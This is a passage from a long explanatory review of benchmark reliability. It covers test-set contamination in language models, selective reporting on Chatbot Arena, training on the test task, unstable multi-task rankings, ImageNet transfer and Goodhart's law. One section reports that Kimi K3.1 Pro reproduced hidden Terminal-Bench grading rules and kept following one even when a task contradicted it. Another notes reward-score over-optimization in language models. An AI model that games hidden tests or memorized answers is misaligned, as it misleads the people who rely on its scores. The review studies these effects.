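The leading models may have avoided the drop because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for just one model. Memorization also can't raise a strong model's score much. If a model can already solve 95% of the problems, knowing all the answers adds only five percentage points.

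To test whether contamination caused the drops, the researchers measured how probable each model considered the text of the GSM8K test set. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. The measure correlated with the size of the drop, but only moderately, at 0.36. The exceptions suggest that contamination is neither necessary nor sufficient:

- Two versions of Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models, yet they overfitted to a similar degree.
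- A model called Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, which may have carried information about GSM8K's solutions.
- The Llemma models had seen a few GSM8K problems, according to their own developers, but showed minimal overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to GSM8K, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it. Picking the best-scoring version would be adaptive overfitting, but the experiment can't show how much it contributed.

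### Small changes to familiar coding tasks

A newer comparison covers AI agents that write software. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats the comparison for two Chinese models.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
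| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

Both drops are larger than any on GSM1k, but they are harder to interpret because the altered tasks may be more difficult than the originals. The comparison includes no human solve rates to check this. Kimi stayed ahead of DeepSeek, but two models are far too few to show that rankings generally stay the same.

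The same study found more specific evidence about Kimi on Terminal-Bench, another benchmark for agents, which grades their work with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying each voice's range. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included the four ranges that the hidden test checks. When it solved tasks normally, its output contained apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

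A capable model could guess some of these rules, since vocal ranges are standard textbook material. But Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, also edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule. Kimi K3.1 kept following the hidden rule, which is hard to explain as a good guess from the instructions.

### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tests for contamination in base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns them into assistants. People usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and then a question. The researchers let four base models keep writing after answering the question. Sometimes a model then wrote other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, that had not appeared in the prompt.

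The researchers counted a test example as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer exactly, apart from capital letters and spacing. For programming problems, a different solution that worked didn't count. One model copied the misspelling "examble" from the original test.

Leakage varied widely across 20 benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the test and MiMo-V2.5-Base 74%, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 7% for Hy3-preview-Base. Such matches are strong evidence that a model was exposed to the test, except on WinoGrande. That benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence can often write the other without having memorized it.

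The researchers then rescored the models, marking every leaked example as wrong. ERNIE fell from first place, with an average of 85.2%, to last, with 68.6%. DeepSeek and Hy3 lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. But this penalty is harsh, because a model may have been able to answer a leaked question without having seen it. The last column of the table shows ERNIE's accuracy on the examples that weren't leaked, as implied by its published scores.

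| Benchmark | Leaked examples | Ordinary score | Score with leaked examples marked wrong | Accuracy on the other examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

On GSM8K, ERNIE was right on about 92% of the leaked problems and 86% of the others. If the others were new to the model, contamination would have added only about five points to its score. They may not have been, because a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from a few points to much more, and only testing the model on new problems could narrow that range. The study proves extensive contamination in ERNIE, but it doesn't show that ERNIE would come last on a fresh test.

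### Publishing the best of many versions

New questions don't protect a benchmark against selective reporting. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, constantly gets new questions from its users. Each user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. A model with a 50-point lead is predicted to win about 57% of the votes.

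*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers saw no academic lab doing the same.

If a company tests $N$ versions with the same true score $\beta$, and each measured score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best measured score is on average

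$$\beta + c_N\,\sigma,$$

where $c_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and about 2.0 for 27.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, which suggests a $\sigma$ of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical versions would gain about 22 points from luck alone.

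Real versions differ in quality, so picking the best one also brings genuine gains. The researchers submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. According to the paper's main text, the best of 20 versions in their simulations scored about 50 points higher than a single submission, but a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points for only ten versions.

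Most of this gain could be real. Suppose the true scores of 20 versions have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the measurement error is again 11 points. The best measured score would then be about 51 points above average, of which only about 8 would be luck. New votes after release would gradually shrink the part due to luck. The ranking would still be unfair to a competitor who could submit only one version, much as the ranking in the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues was unfair when only one model was tuned on the test set.

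Companies with more models on the site also collect more of its prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. To test how much this data helps, they trained a model on different mixtures. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related automatic test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks.

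Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and has an interest in the outcome. They disclose this and acknowledge that the site began as an academic project and that these practices may have developed gradually. They mainly recommend publishing every score and capping the number of private versions, for example at three per company.

### Training for the type of question

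The Arena experiment is an example of training on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), who introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, don't consider the practice misconduct. Some developers add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data. Others try several mixtures of text and keep whichever gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that openly targets benchmarks. It ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and by default keeps the top 10% of the text.

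Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They wanted to know whether newer models were better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation, so they fitted the formula

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta N + r.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy stays at $r$ until $\log C$ reaches the threshold $c$, and $\alpha$ determines how fast it improves afterwards. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so $\theta$ is the advantage of the newer models. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

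The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, or fine-tuning, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant. As a check, they fine-tuned only some of the older models. This recreated the original gap, and further fine-tuning of both groups closed it again.

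Newer models probably did better on MMLU because they had become better at multiple-choice tests, not because of contamination. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the standard method is to check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage there. When the researchers listed the answers as options A to D instead, a gap of roughly the same size as on MMLU appeared. When they removed the multiple-choice format from MMLU, the gap there vanished. If the newer models had memorized the answers, that should have helped them in either format.

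In the terms used for image benchmarks, this is misspecification error, because accuracy on new questions of the same kind does rise. A better MMLU score is misleading only if someone takes it to mean broader knowledge. The distinction is less clear on GSM8K, because a model trained on many mathematics problems is better at mathematics, which benefits someone who uses the model as it is. Comparing models after equal fine-tuning instead shows which would be the best starting point for further training.

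### Rankings after equal preparation

The preparation changed the models' rankings considerably. The average model moved 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and the largest moves were 21 and 16 places, respectively. No model moved more than five places on the new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

A different ranking isn't necessarily a better one, so Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*) tested whether different benchmarks produce similar rankings when models are equally prepared. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using that benchmark's training examples, and then ranked the models on each benchmark.

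They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without preparation, the average $\tau$ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average. With equal preparation, it rose to 0.76, or 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, but their $\tau$ was only 0.55 before preparation and rose to 0.84 after it, so the earlier disagreement wasn't simply due to benchmarks testing different skills.

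*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for GSM8K and MathQA with a reinforcement learning method that needs no training examples for the task, so it can also be used on the many newer benchmarks that consist only of a test set.

However, the 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such large differences in size make it easier for benchmarks to produce similar rankings. Agreement among close competitors could be much lower. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to help more than a fifth of the models. And nobody outside the leading companies can give those companies' closed models the same preparation, so the method doesn't yet apply to the rankings that attract the most attention.

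### Many tasks, one ranking

Even perfectly measured scores can produce an unstable ranking if a benchmark combines many tasks. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores. Others count how often each model beats another on a task, and there a new model can change the order of the old ones. Take nine tasks with these results:

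| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after model D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, models A and B each have 10 wins and C has 7. When model D is added, it loses to B on all nine tasks but beats A on three. B gains nine wins and A gains six, so B now leads A by 19 to 16, although neither model has changed. Arrow's theorem, a result about elections, implies that no method of combining rankings can always avoid such effects while meeting a few other basic conditions.

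Averages have a different weakness, because label noise in one task can change the overall ranking without changing the order on any single task. Suppose model A leads model B by four points on one task and trails by three on another. Replacing half the labels on the first task with random ones would shrink A's lead there to about two points, which would put B ahead overall.

Zhang and Hardt studied 18 benchmark rankings and found that those with more varied tasks were more sensitive to such irrelevant changes. They measured the largest change in rank they could cause, so everyday changes may affect rankings less. This instability is unrelated to overfitting, and new test questions wouldn't fix it. The theorem that leaderboards with many criteria are easier to overfit is about a different problem.

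Combining tasks also lets a developer gain places by training on only some of them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) compare this to bribing voters. They prove that choosing which datasets to train on is NP-hard under some counting rules, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. A particular leaderboard may still be easy to manipulate, so they also derive formulas for the smallest number of datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place.

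### What survives from the ImageNet era

Much of the measured progress is real. Even the models that overfitted most on GSM8K could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored six points lower on these but still solved more than half, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many parameters. Claims about efficiency are less reliable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy for each amount of computation. When they prepared the models equally, the apparent improvement since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

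Rankings stay stable mainly when the competing models have had similar preparation, as they did when everyone trained on ImageNet. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt compares ranking models with unequal preparation to ranking students who have crammed for an exam to different degrees. A published ranking of language models reflects both ability and preparation, so someone who uses it to pick a model for further training may pick the wrong one. Absolute scores were already unreliable on ImageNet, and contamination makes them even less reliable.

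It is harder to tell whether adaptive overfitting itself has remained small. It had little effect on SQuAD, so language tasks aren't especially vulnerable to it. Contamination and adaptive overfitting would both make a model score lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the leading models showed almost no drop. Neither can have inflated their GSM8K scores by much, although models that solve nearly every problem had little room for inflation. For the models that did drop, we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

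## Do benchmark gains carry over to other data and real uses?

Benchmark gains usually carry over to similar data, but less reliably to the tasks people want models for. When researchers retrained nine network designs on a very different set of web photographs, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. But on most of six practical tasks, such as grading eye disease, higher ImageNet accuracy brought hardly any improvement once it exceeded 70%. Some of the later progress on ImageNet also came from learning which of several correct labels an image was likely to have been given. These failures are misspecification error rather than adaptive overfitting, because they would remain even with unlimited fresh test images.

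### From ImageNet to other photographs

Someone who wants to recognize flowers but has only a few thousand labelled pictures often starts with a network already trained on ImageNet. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, 2018) tested whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy are better starting points. They took 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8% and used each in three ways on 12 other datasets, including food, cars, pets and textures.

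| How they used each network | Correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| Keep the network fixed and train a simple classifier on its output | 0.99 |
| Continue training the whole network on the new data | 0.96 |
| Train the same design from scratch on the new data | 0.55 |

Small datasets explain much of the low correlation in the last row. The correlation was 0.29 on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training examples and 0.86 on the larger ones.

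The 0.99 correlation depends on how the networks were trained. When the researchers kept published networks fixed instead of retraining them all in the same way, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four common training choices, including label smoothing, which discourages a network from giving any answer a probability close to 1. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, often raising it, but lowered average accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. Selecting them by ImageNet score could therefore have produced a network that did worse on the other datasets. The effect was much smaller when the researchers continued training the whole network.

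*ImageNot* is a more demanding test because Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt tried to make it as different from ImageNet as possible, keeping only the size of 1,000 classes and about 1,000 images per class. They started from 5.8 billion captioned web images, listed the nouns in the captions and removed any that belonged to an ImageNet class. For each remaining class, a language model picked the images whose captions best matched the dictionary definition. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network could tell ImageNot images from ImageNet images with 97% accuracy, compared with 53% for the old and new CIFAR-10 images.

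Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs from scratch, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt. They fixed the same tuning budget for every design in advance, so that they couldn't keep adjusting one until it reached its expected rank. All nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A random order would have had a 1 in 362,880 chance of matching exactly.

The relative gains in accuracy were also similar. From AlexNet to the best design, accuracy rose from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, a factor of about 1.5 on both. But the best design removed about two-thirds of AlexNet's errors on ImageNet and only one-third on ImageNot, partly because no model can reliably predict ImageNot's wrong labels.

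ImageNot's creators suggest that a decade of work on it could have produced the same advances. Their experiment supports only part of this claim, by showing that ImageNot would have ranked the nine designs correctly. All nine became famous partly by doing well on ImageNet, so we don't know what researchers would have invented if they had been competing on a different dataset.

### Straight lines, and where they break

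People often have to use a model in a new setting without retraining it. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied how well a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on data from elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on the probit scale. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that a straight line accounts for.

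| Training data | New test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The same ten classes, with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | Cameras in new places | 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet, 0.536 for the others |

On CIFAR-10 and several of the other datasets, longer training, more data and different hyperparameters all moved models along the line relating accuracy on the familiar test to accuracy on the new data. The familiar test is therefore useful for choosing between models, because the one that does better on it will probably do better on the new data too.

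One exception was a medical task, in which models had to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained when the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Accuracy on the training hospitals was therefore nearly useless for choosing among these models.

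Models that do better on familiar data sometimes do worse on new data. For example, a model might learn that cows stand on grass, which helps with typical photographs but hurts when the cow is on a beach. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this pattern on several real datasets. According to Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, noisy training data and irrelevant features can be enough to cause it.

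Such reversals may be more common than the straight lines suggest, because an average can hide them. Suppose a better model raises accuracy from 70% to 80% on nine-tenths of the new images but lowers it from 60% to 40% on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises, from 69% to 76%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets for groups of images on which better models do worse, and found them. The images in these groups also had recognizable features in common, which makes it less likely that the search turned them up by chance. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) argues that many of these test sets show a straight line only because they leave out the harmful changes they are supposed to test.

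### Reading comprehension outside Wikipedia

SQuAD models showed little sign of overfitting on new questions about Wikipedia. Miller and colleagues also had workers write about 10,000 questions on each of three other kinds of text, using the same instructions. After practising on 500 questions, the researchers answered about 1,000 from each set themselves. The last column of the table shows how many points of F1, SQuAD's usual score, models gained on the new text for each point gained on the original test.

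| Source of the text | Average change, models | Average change, people | Gain per point on the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | −3.8 | −0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit posts | −14.0 | −2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon product reviews | −17.4 | −3.0 | 1.36 |

Progress on SQuAD carried over to product reviews, where a model that led by 10 points on Wikipedia led by about 14. As with CIFAR-10, a slope above 1 doesn't show that better models were more robust. But the best models, which had matched people on Wikipedia, were clearly behind them on Reddit and Amazon. The human scores suggest that the product questions were only about three points harder, so most of the models' 17-point drop came from the models themselves. Someone who saw only the original leaderboard could have concluded that these models read as well as people, when they did so only on certain kinds of text.

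### Tasks from clinics, farms and forests

Kornblith and colleagues used 12 datasets that, like ImageNet, all came from the web. For *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt chose six datasets collected for a practical purpose, four of them from popular Kaggle competitions. They adapted 19 ImageNet networks to each task and tuned them extensively. The table covers the networks with ImageNet accuracy above 70%, and all scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

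| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Identify animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Locate proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Detect skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Diagnose diseased cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Classify land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

Across the full range of networks, which started at 57% accuracy, the trends looked much stronger. Early progress on ImageNet therefore helped with these tasks, while later progress mostly didn't. Correlations tend to be weaker over a narrow range of accuracies, but the networks in the 2018 study covered an even narrower range. Fang and colleagues also found a strong correlation for CIFAR-10 with their own procedure, so the procedure doesn't explain the weak correlations on the other datasets.

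Another possible explanation is that the tasks were too easy to show any improvement. This is probably true of the satellite images, on which most networks exceeded 99%. It isn't true of eye disease, where scores could still improve a lot, but a better ImageNet design didn't raise them. Stronger variation in the colours and angles of the training images raised the score by about 0.03 (the maximum score is 1). With this and other changes, including extra training data, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 on Kaggle's private leaderboard. The much deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890 with similar changes, and the winning entry scored 0.936.

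Fang and colleagues suspect that whether ImageNet gains carry over depends mainly on whether the images come from the web. Visual similarity to ImageNet is a poor predictor. The task that benefited most used protein slides, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, and a task using ordinary photographs of leaves hardly benefited.

### Learning the habits of the labellers

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the 50,000 validation images, partly to test how much ImageNet's limit of one label per image matters. They used several models to suggest labels. They kept the original label if all the models agreed with it, and otherwise had five people judge each suggestion. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and they dropped the remaining images. With these labels, a model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of the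 image's labels.

Each point gained on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the models tested, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

The class "desktop computer" shows how a model can gain on one set of labels but not the other. Most of these photographs also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that switches its answer from "monitor" to "desktop computer" gains on the original labels but not on the new ones, which accept either. Picking at random among the correct labels would match the original label on about 30% of these images. The best models matched it on 71%, and the older VGG16 had already reached 60%. Models could do this because the training labels came from the same process as the original test labels, which let them learn which object usually supplied the label.

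Mistakes in the new labels might also flatten the slope, but they wouldn't explain how models beat a random choice among correct answers. ImageNetV2 couldn't reveal the problem because its images also have one label each, assigned in a similar way. So later gains could carry over almost fully to fresh images and still be only half as large on better labels.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effort that found more errors. Seven trained annotators worked through the validation images with suggestions from AI models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that showed none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images deserved more than one label.

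The correction helped some models much more than others. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, the best image classifier in the comparison, stayed at about 91%. Of the ten models, the top two and bottom three kept their ranks, but the middle five all changed. On images with a single object and a wrong original label, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%, although EVA-02 was far better overall. This suggests that classifiers trained on ImageNet had learned some of its mistakes. However, the annotators saw suggestions from models similar to GPT-5.4, which may have tilted the new labels slightly in its favour.

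### Does the test measure what its name says?

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with intelligence tests. A person's score on number puzzles is a fact, but whether it reflects general intelligence needs a separate argument. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this idea to benchmarks. They write the argument as

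$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ for additional assumptions and $I$ for the conclusion. A broader conclusion needs more assumptions, and each needs its own evidence. For ImageNet they distinguish three steps:

- **Generalization:** the scores hold for new images from the same source. The replications support this fairly well.
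- **Extrapolation:** they hold on other image benchmarks. This mostly fails for accuracy but works for rankings.
- **Conceptualization:** they reflect skill at image classification in general. This is plausible within limits, but giving each image one label weakens it.

Using a score to make a decision requires still more, such as evidence that the model treats different groups fairly.

The same reasoning applies to low scores. In a 2017 challenge, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, based on surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. The models might have done better with data on more families or with facts that the surveys left out, so the low scores alone don't show that lives are unpredictable.

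### Rankings or scores

In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls rankings, rather than scores, "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. On this view, it doesn't matter much that accuracy falls by a dozen points on new images, because the purpose of a benchmark is to identify the better method. Hardt accepts critics' objections that benchmarks narrow research, reward gaming and give a false picture of what models can do, especially compared with people, and that the data are biased and the people who label them poorly paid. But Hardt thinks we still need to explain why benchmarks produced so much progress.

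The evidence supports Hardt on comparing methods for web images, since their rankings held even when ImageNot replaced ImageNet. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) give another reason why scores drop. ImageNet's makers chose images by looking at them, which favoured stereotypical examples, so models do much worse on images chosen by caption alone.

But a hospital can't tell from a ranking whether the best available model is good enough to use, and the tumour detectors show that it can't tell from a 95% score either. The critics are also right that a single benchmark can narrow research. If more varied training images help with eye disease and a newer network design doesn't, researchers who compete on ImageNet have little reason to find out. Fang and colleagues' results are also a problem for the rankings thesis, because the order of good models on ImageNet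 did not reliably predict their order on most of the practical tasks.

A ranking based on more relevant data predicts performance better. For four of the six practical tasks, a model's average score on the other five predicted its rank better than ImageNet accuracy did. Fang and colleagues therefore suggest using the average across all six as a benchmark.

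## Is small adaptive overfitting evidence against strong Goodhart effects?

Small adaptive overfitting is strong evidence against strong Goodhart effects when researchers choose models by their scores on a large held-out test set, but weak evidence about other proxies. Years of competition on fixed test sets brought real gains and no general reversal. But a test score differs from population accuracy only because of chance in which examples were drawn. In theory, selecting for that kind of error wastes some effort but does no harm. Further optimization can become harmful when a proxy's errors are occasionally enormous or tend to come with bad outcomes. Researchers have repeatedly seen this when optimizing language models against learned reward scores, under selection pressure similar to ImageNet's by one rough measure.

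### The case for a yes

If strong Goodhart effects were the usual result of aiming at a measure, ImageNet should have been an easy place to find one, because the measure never changed and anyone could compute a score at any time. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt recalls that companies competed to best tell dog breeds apart, and that ImageNet supported real improvements for nearly a decade. According to statistical theory, all of that progress could have been false, but the gains carried over to the new ImageNet images, and those on MNIST carried over to the lost digits.

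Famous benchmarks may be a biased sample, because researchers would have abandoned any that gave misleading results. But the Kaggle study selected competitions by number of submissions, not fame, and it also found little overfitting, even though contestants were competing for prizes and had a public score to optimize.

The usual evidence for Goodhart's law has the opposite bias, because people mostly repeat stories about measures that failed. In one popular story, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) retells the story but calls it a supposed event. The benchmark studies counted successes as well as failures.

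Selecting on held-out scores sometimes makes a model slightly worse. About one in ten of the automated tuning runs that had something to gain ended with a worse model than it started with. So the evidence supports the claim that such reversals are uncommon, but not that they never happen.

### Overfitting as the model for a stronger law

In 2022, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein drew nearly the opposite lesson from overfitting, proposing a "strong version" of Goodhart's law. It holds that when people optimize a measure effectively, they do worse on the underlying goal, often much worse than if they had not optimized at all. The law is modeled on ordinary training. As a network fits its training set, its accuracy on other data improves, levels off, and then often falls while the training score keeps rising. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that schools, markets and governments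 can fail in the same way.

In Sohl-Dickstein's argument, the proxy is the score on the training set and the goal is accuracy on the test set. In the replications, the proxy is the test score itself. A training algorithm can adjust millions of parameters to fit individual training labels, while a researcher usually gets one number per model from the test set. A network can therefore be badly overfitted to its training set and still have a test score that accurately estimates its performance on new data.

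Early stopping, which Sohl-Dickstein considers the most effective remedy for strong Goodhart effects, relies on adaptive overfitting being small. It means checking the model on held-out data during training and stopping when that score gets worse, which works only if the held-out data remain reliable after many checks. The replications suggest that they usually do.

The essay also includes an example that limits its law by showing that, even in training, a more powerful optimizer doesn't always do more harm. Sohl-Dickstein fitted models with 4, 10 and 10,000 parameters to the same ten data points. The model with 10 parameters could fit the points only by swinging wildly elsewhere, while the one with 10,000 fitted them just as well and passed smoothly between them.

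### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The last column shows how far the benchmark studies tested each one.

| Type | How the measure fails | Example | Tested by the benchmark studies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | A model guesses ten unclear digits correctly | Yes, directly |
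| Extremal | At extreme scores, the usual relationship with the goal breaks down | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit | Only partly |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure, or something that affects it, without improving the goal | A teacher alters the grades | Hardly for ImageNet, more for language models |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | People breed cobras for the reward | Mainly through deliberate attacks |

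The replications were a good test of regressional Goodhart because fresh images from the same source remove lucky errors. They were a poor test of extremal Goodhart if the goal is usefulness rather than population accuracy, because the new images have the same kinds of label as the old ones. The relabelled ImageNet images were a better test of extremal Goodhart. Among the stronger models, only about half of each gain on the original labels carried over to the new labels, which is a weak Goodhart effect but not a reversal.

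Contamination of language models is a causal failure, since a model that has memorized the answers scores higher without being more capable. Kaggle competitions are a mild test of the adversarial type. Contestants had their own goals, but the hidden private score gave them a reason to want what the organizers wanted.

The studies were therefore most thorough on the regressional type, which is the easiest to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of unsolved problems in the theory of rational agents, makes the same assessment, and Bayesian statistics provides a correction for this type. The extremal type is harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden. Manheim and Garrabrant add that no choice of measure can avoid regressional effects, so the practical question is how large they are.

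### How much selection loses to luck

Suppose that each model's score $M$ is the sum of its true quality $G$ and an independent error $Z$, and that both follow normal distributions. If $Z$ averages zero, a model with score $m$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\,\bigl(m-\mathbb{E}[G]\bigr).$$

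The fraction is the share of a model's apparent lead that is real. The rest, $\operatorname{Var}(Z)/(\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(Z))$, is luck.

For a network with 75.6% accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.19 points. The table shows the formula's results for the best-scoring of 1,000 models chosen in advance. The "true spread" is the standard deviation of the models' quality. In the last row, the score also includes misspecification error with a standard deviation of 2 points, for instance because some models are better at guessing which of an image's several correct labels the dataset uses.

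| True spread | Sampling error | Misspecification error | Apparent gain over the average model | Real gain | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.19 points | none | 6.5 points | 6.5 points | 1% |
| 0.2 points | 0.19 points | none | 0.9 points | 0.5 points | 47% |
| 2 points | 0.19 points | 2 points | 9.2 points | 4.6 points | 50% |

Sampling error hardly matters when models differ a lot, but when they are nearly equal, almost half of the winner's lead is luck. The second row somewhat overstates the loss for real networks, because they share many of their errors. At the average similarity found on ImageNet, the part of the sampling error that affects comparisons shrinks to about 0.12 points, and the loss falls to about 27%.

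A larger test set would barely change the third row, since half the gain would still be lost with unlimited test images. A replication with the same kind of labels wouldn't reveal the loss either, because more than 99% of the apparent gain would appear again.

### Why this model can't produce a reversal

In the formula, the real share of a lead is always positive, so a higher score means higher expected quality, however extreme the score. The model therefore allows weak Goodhart effects but no strong ones.

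Independence isn't essential to this result. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to be correlated with the goal while keeping both normal. For high scores, expected quality then rises with the score at the rate

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c},$$

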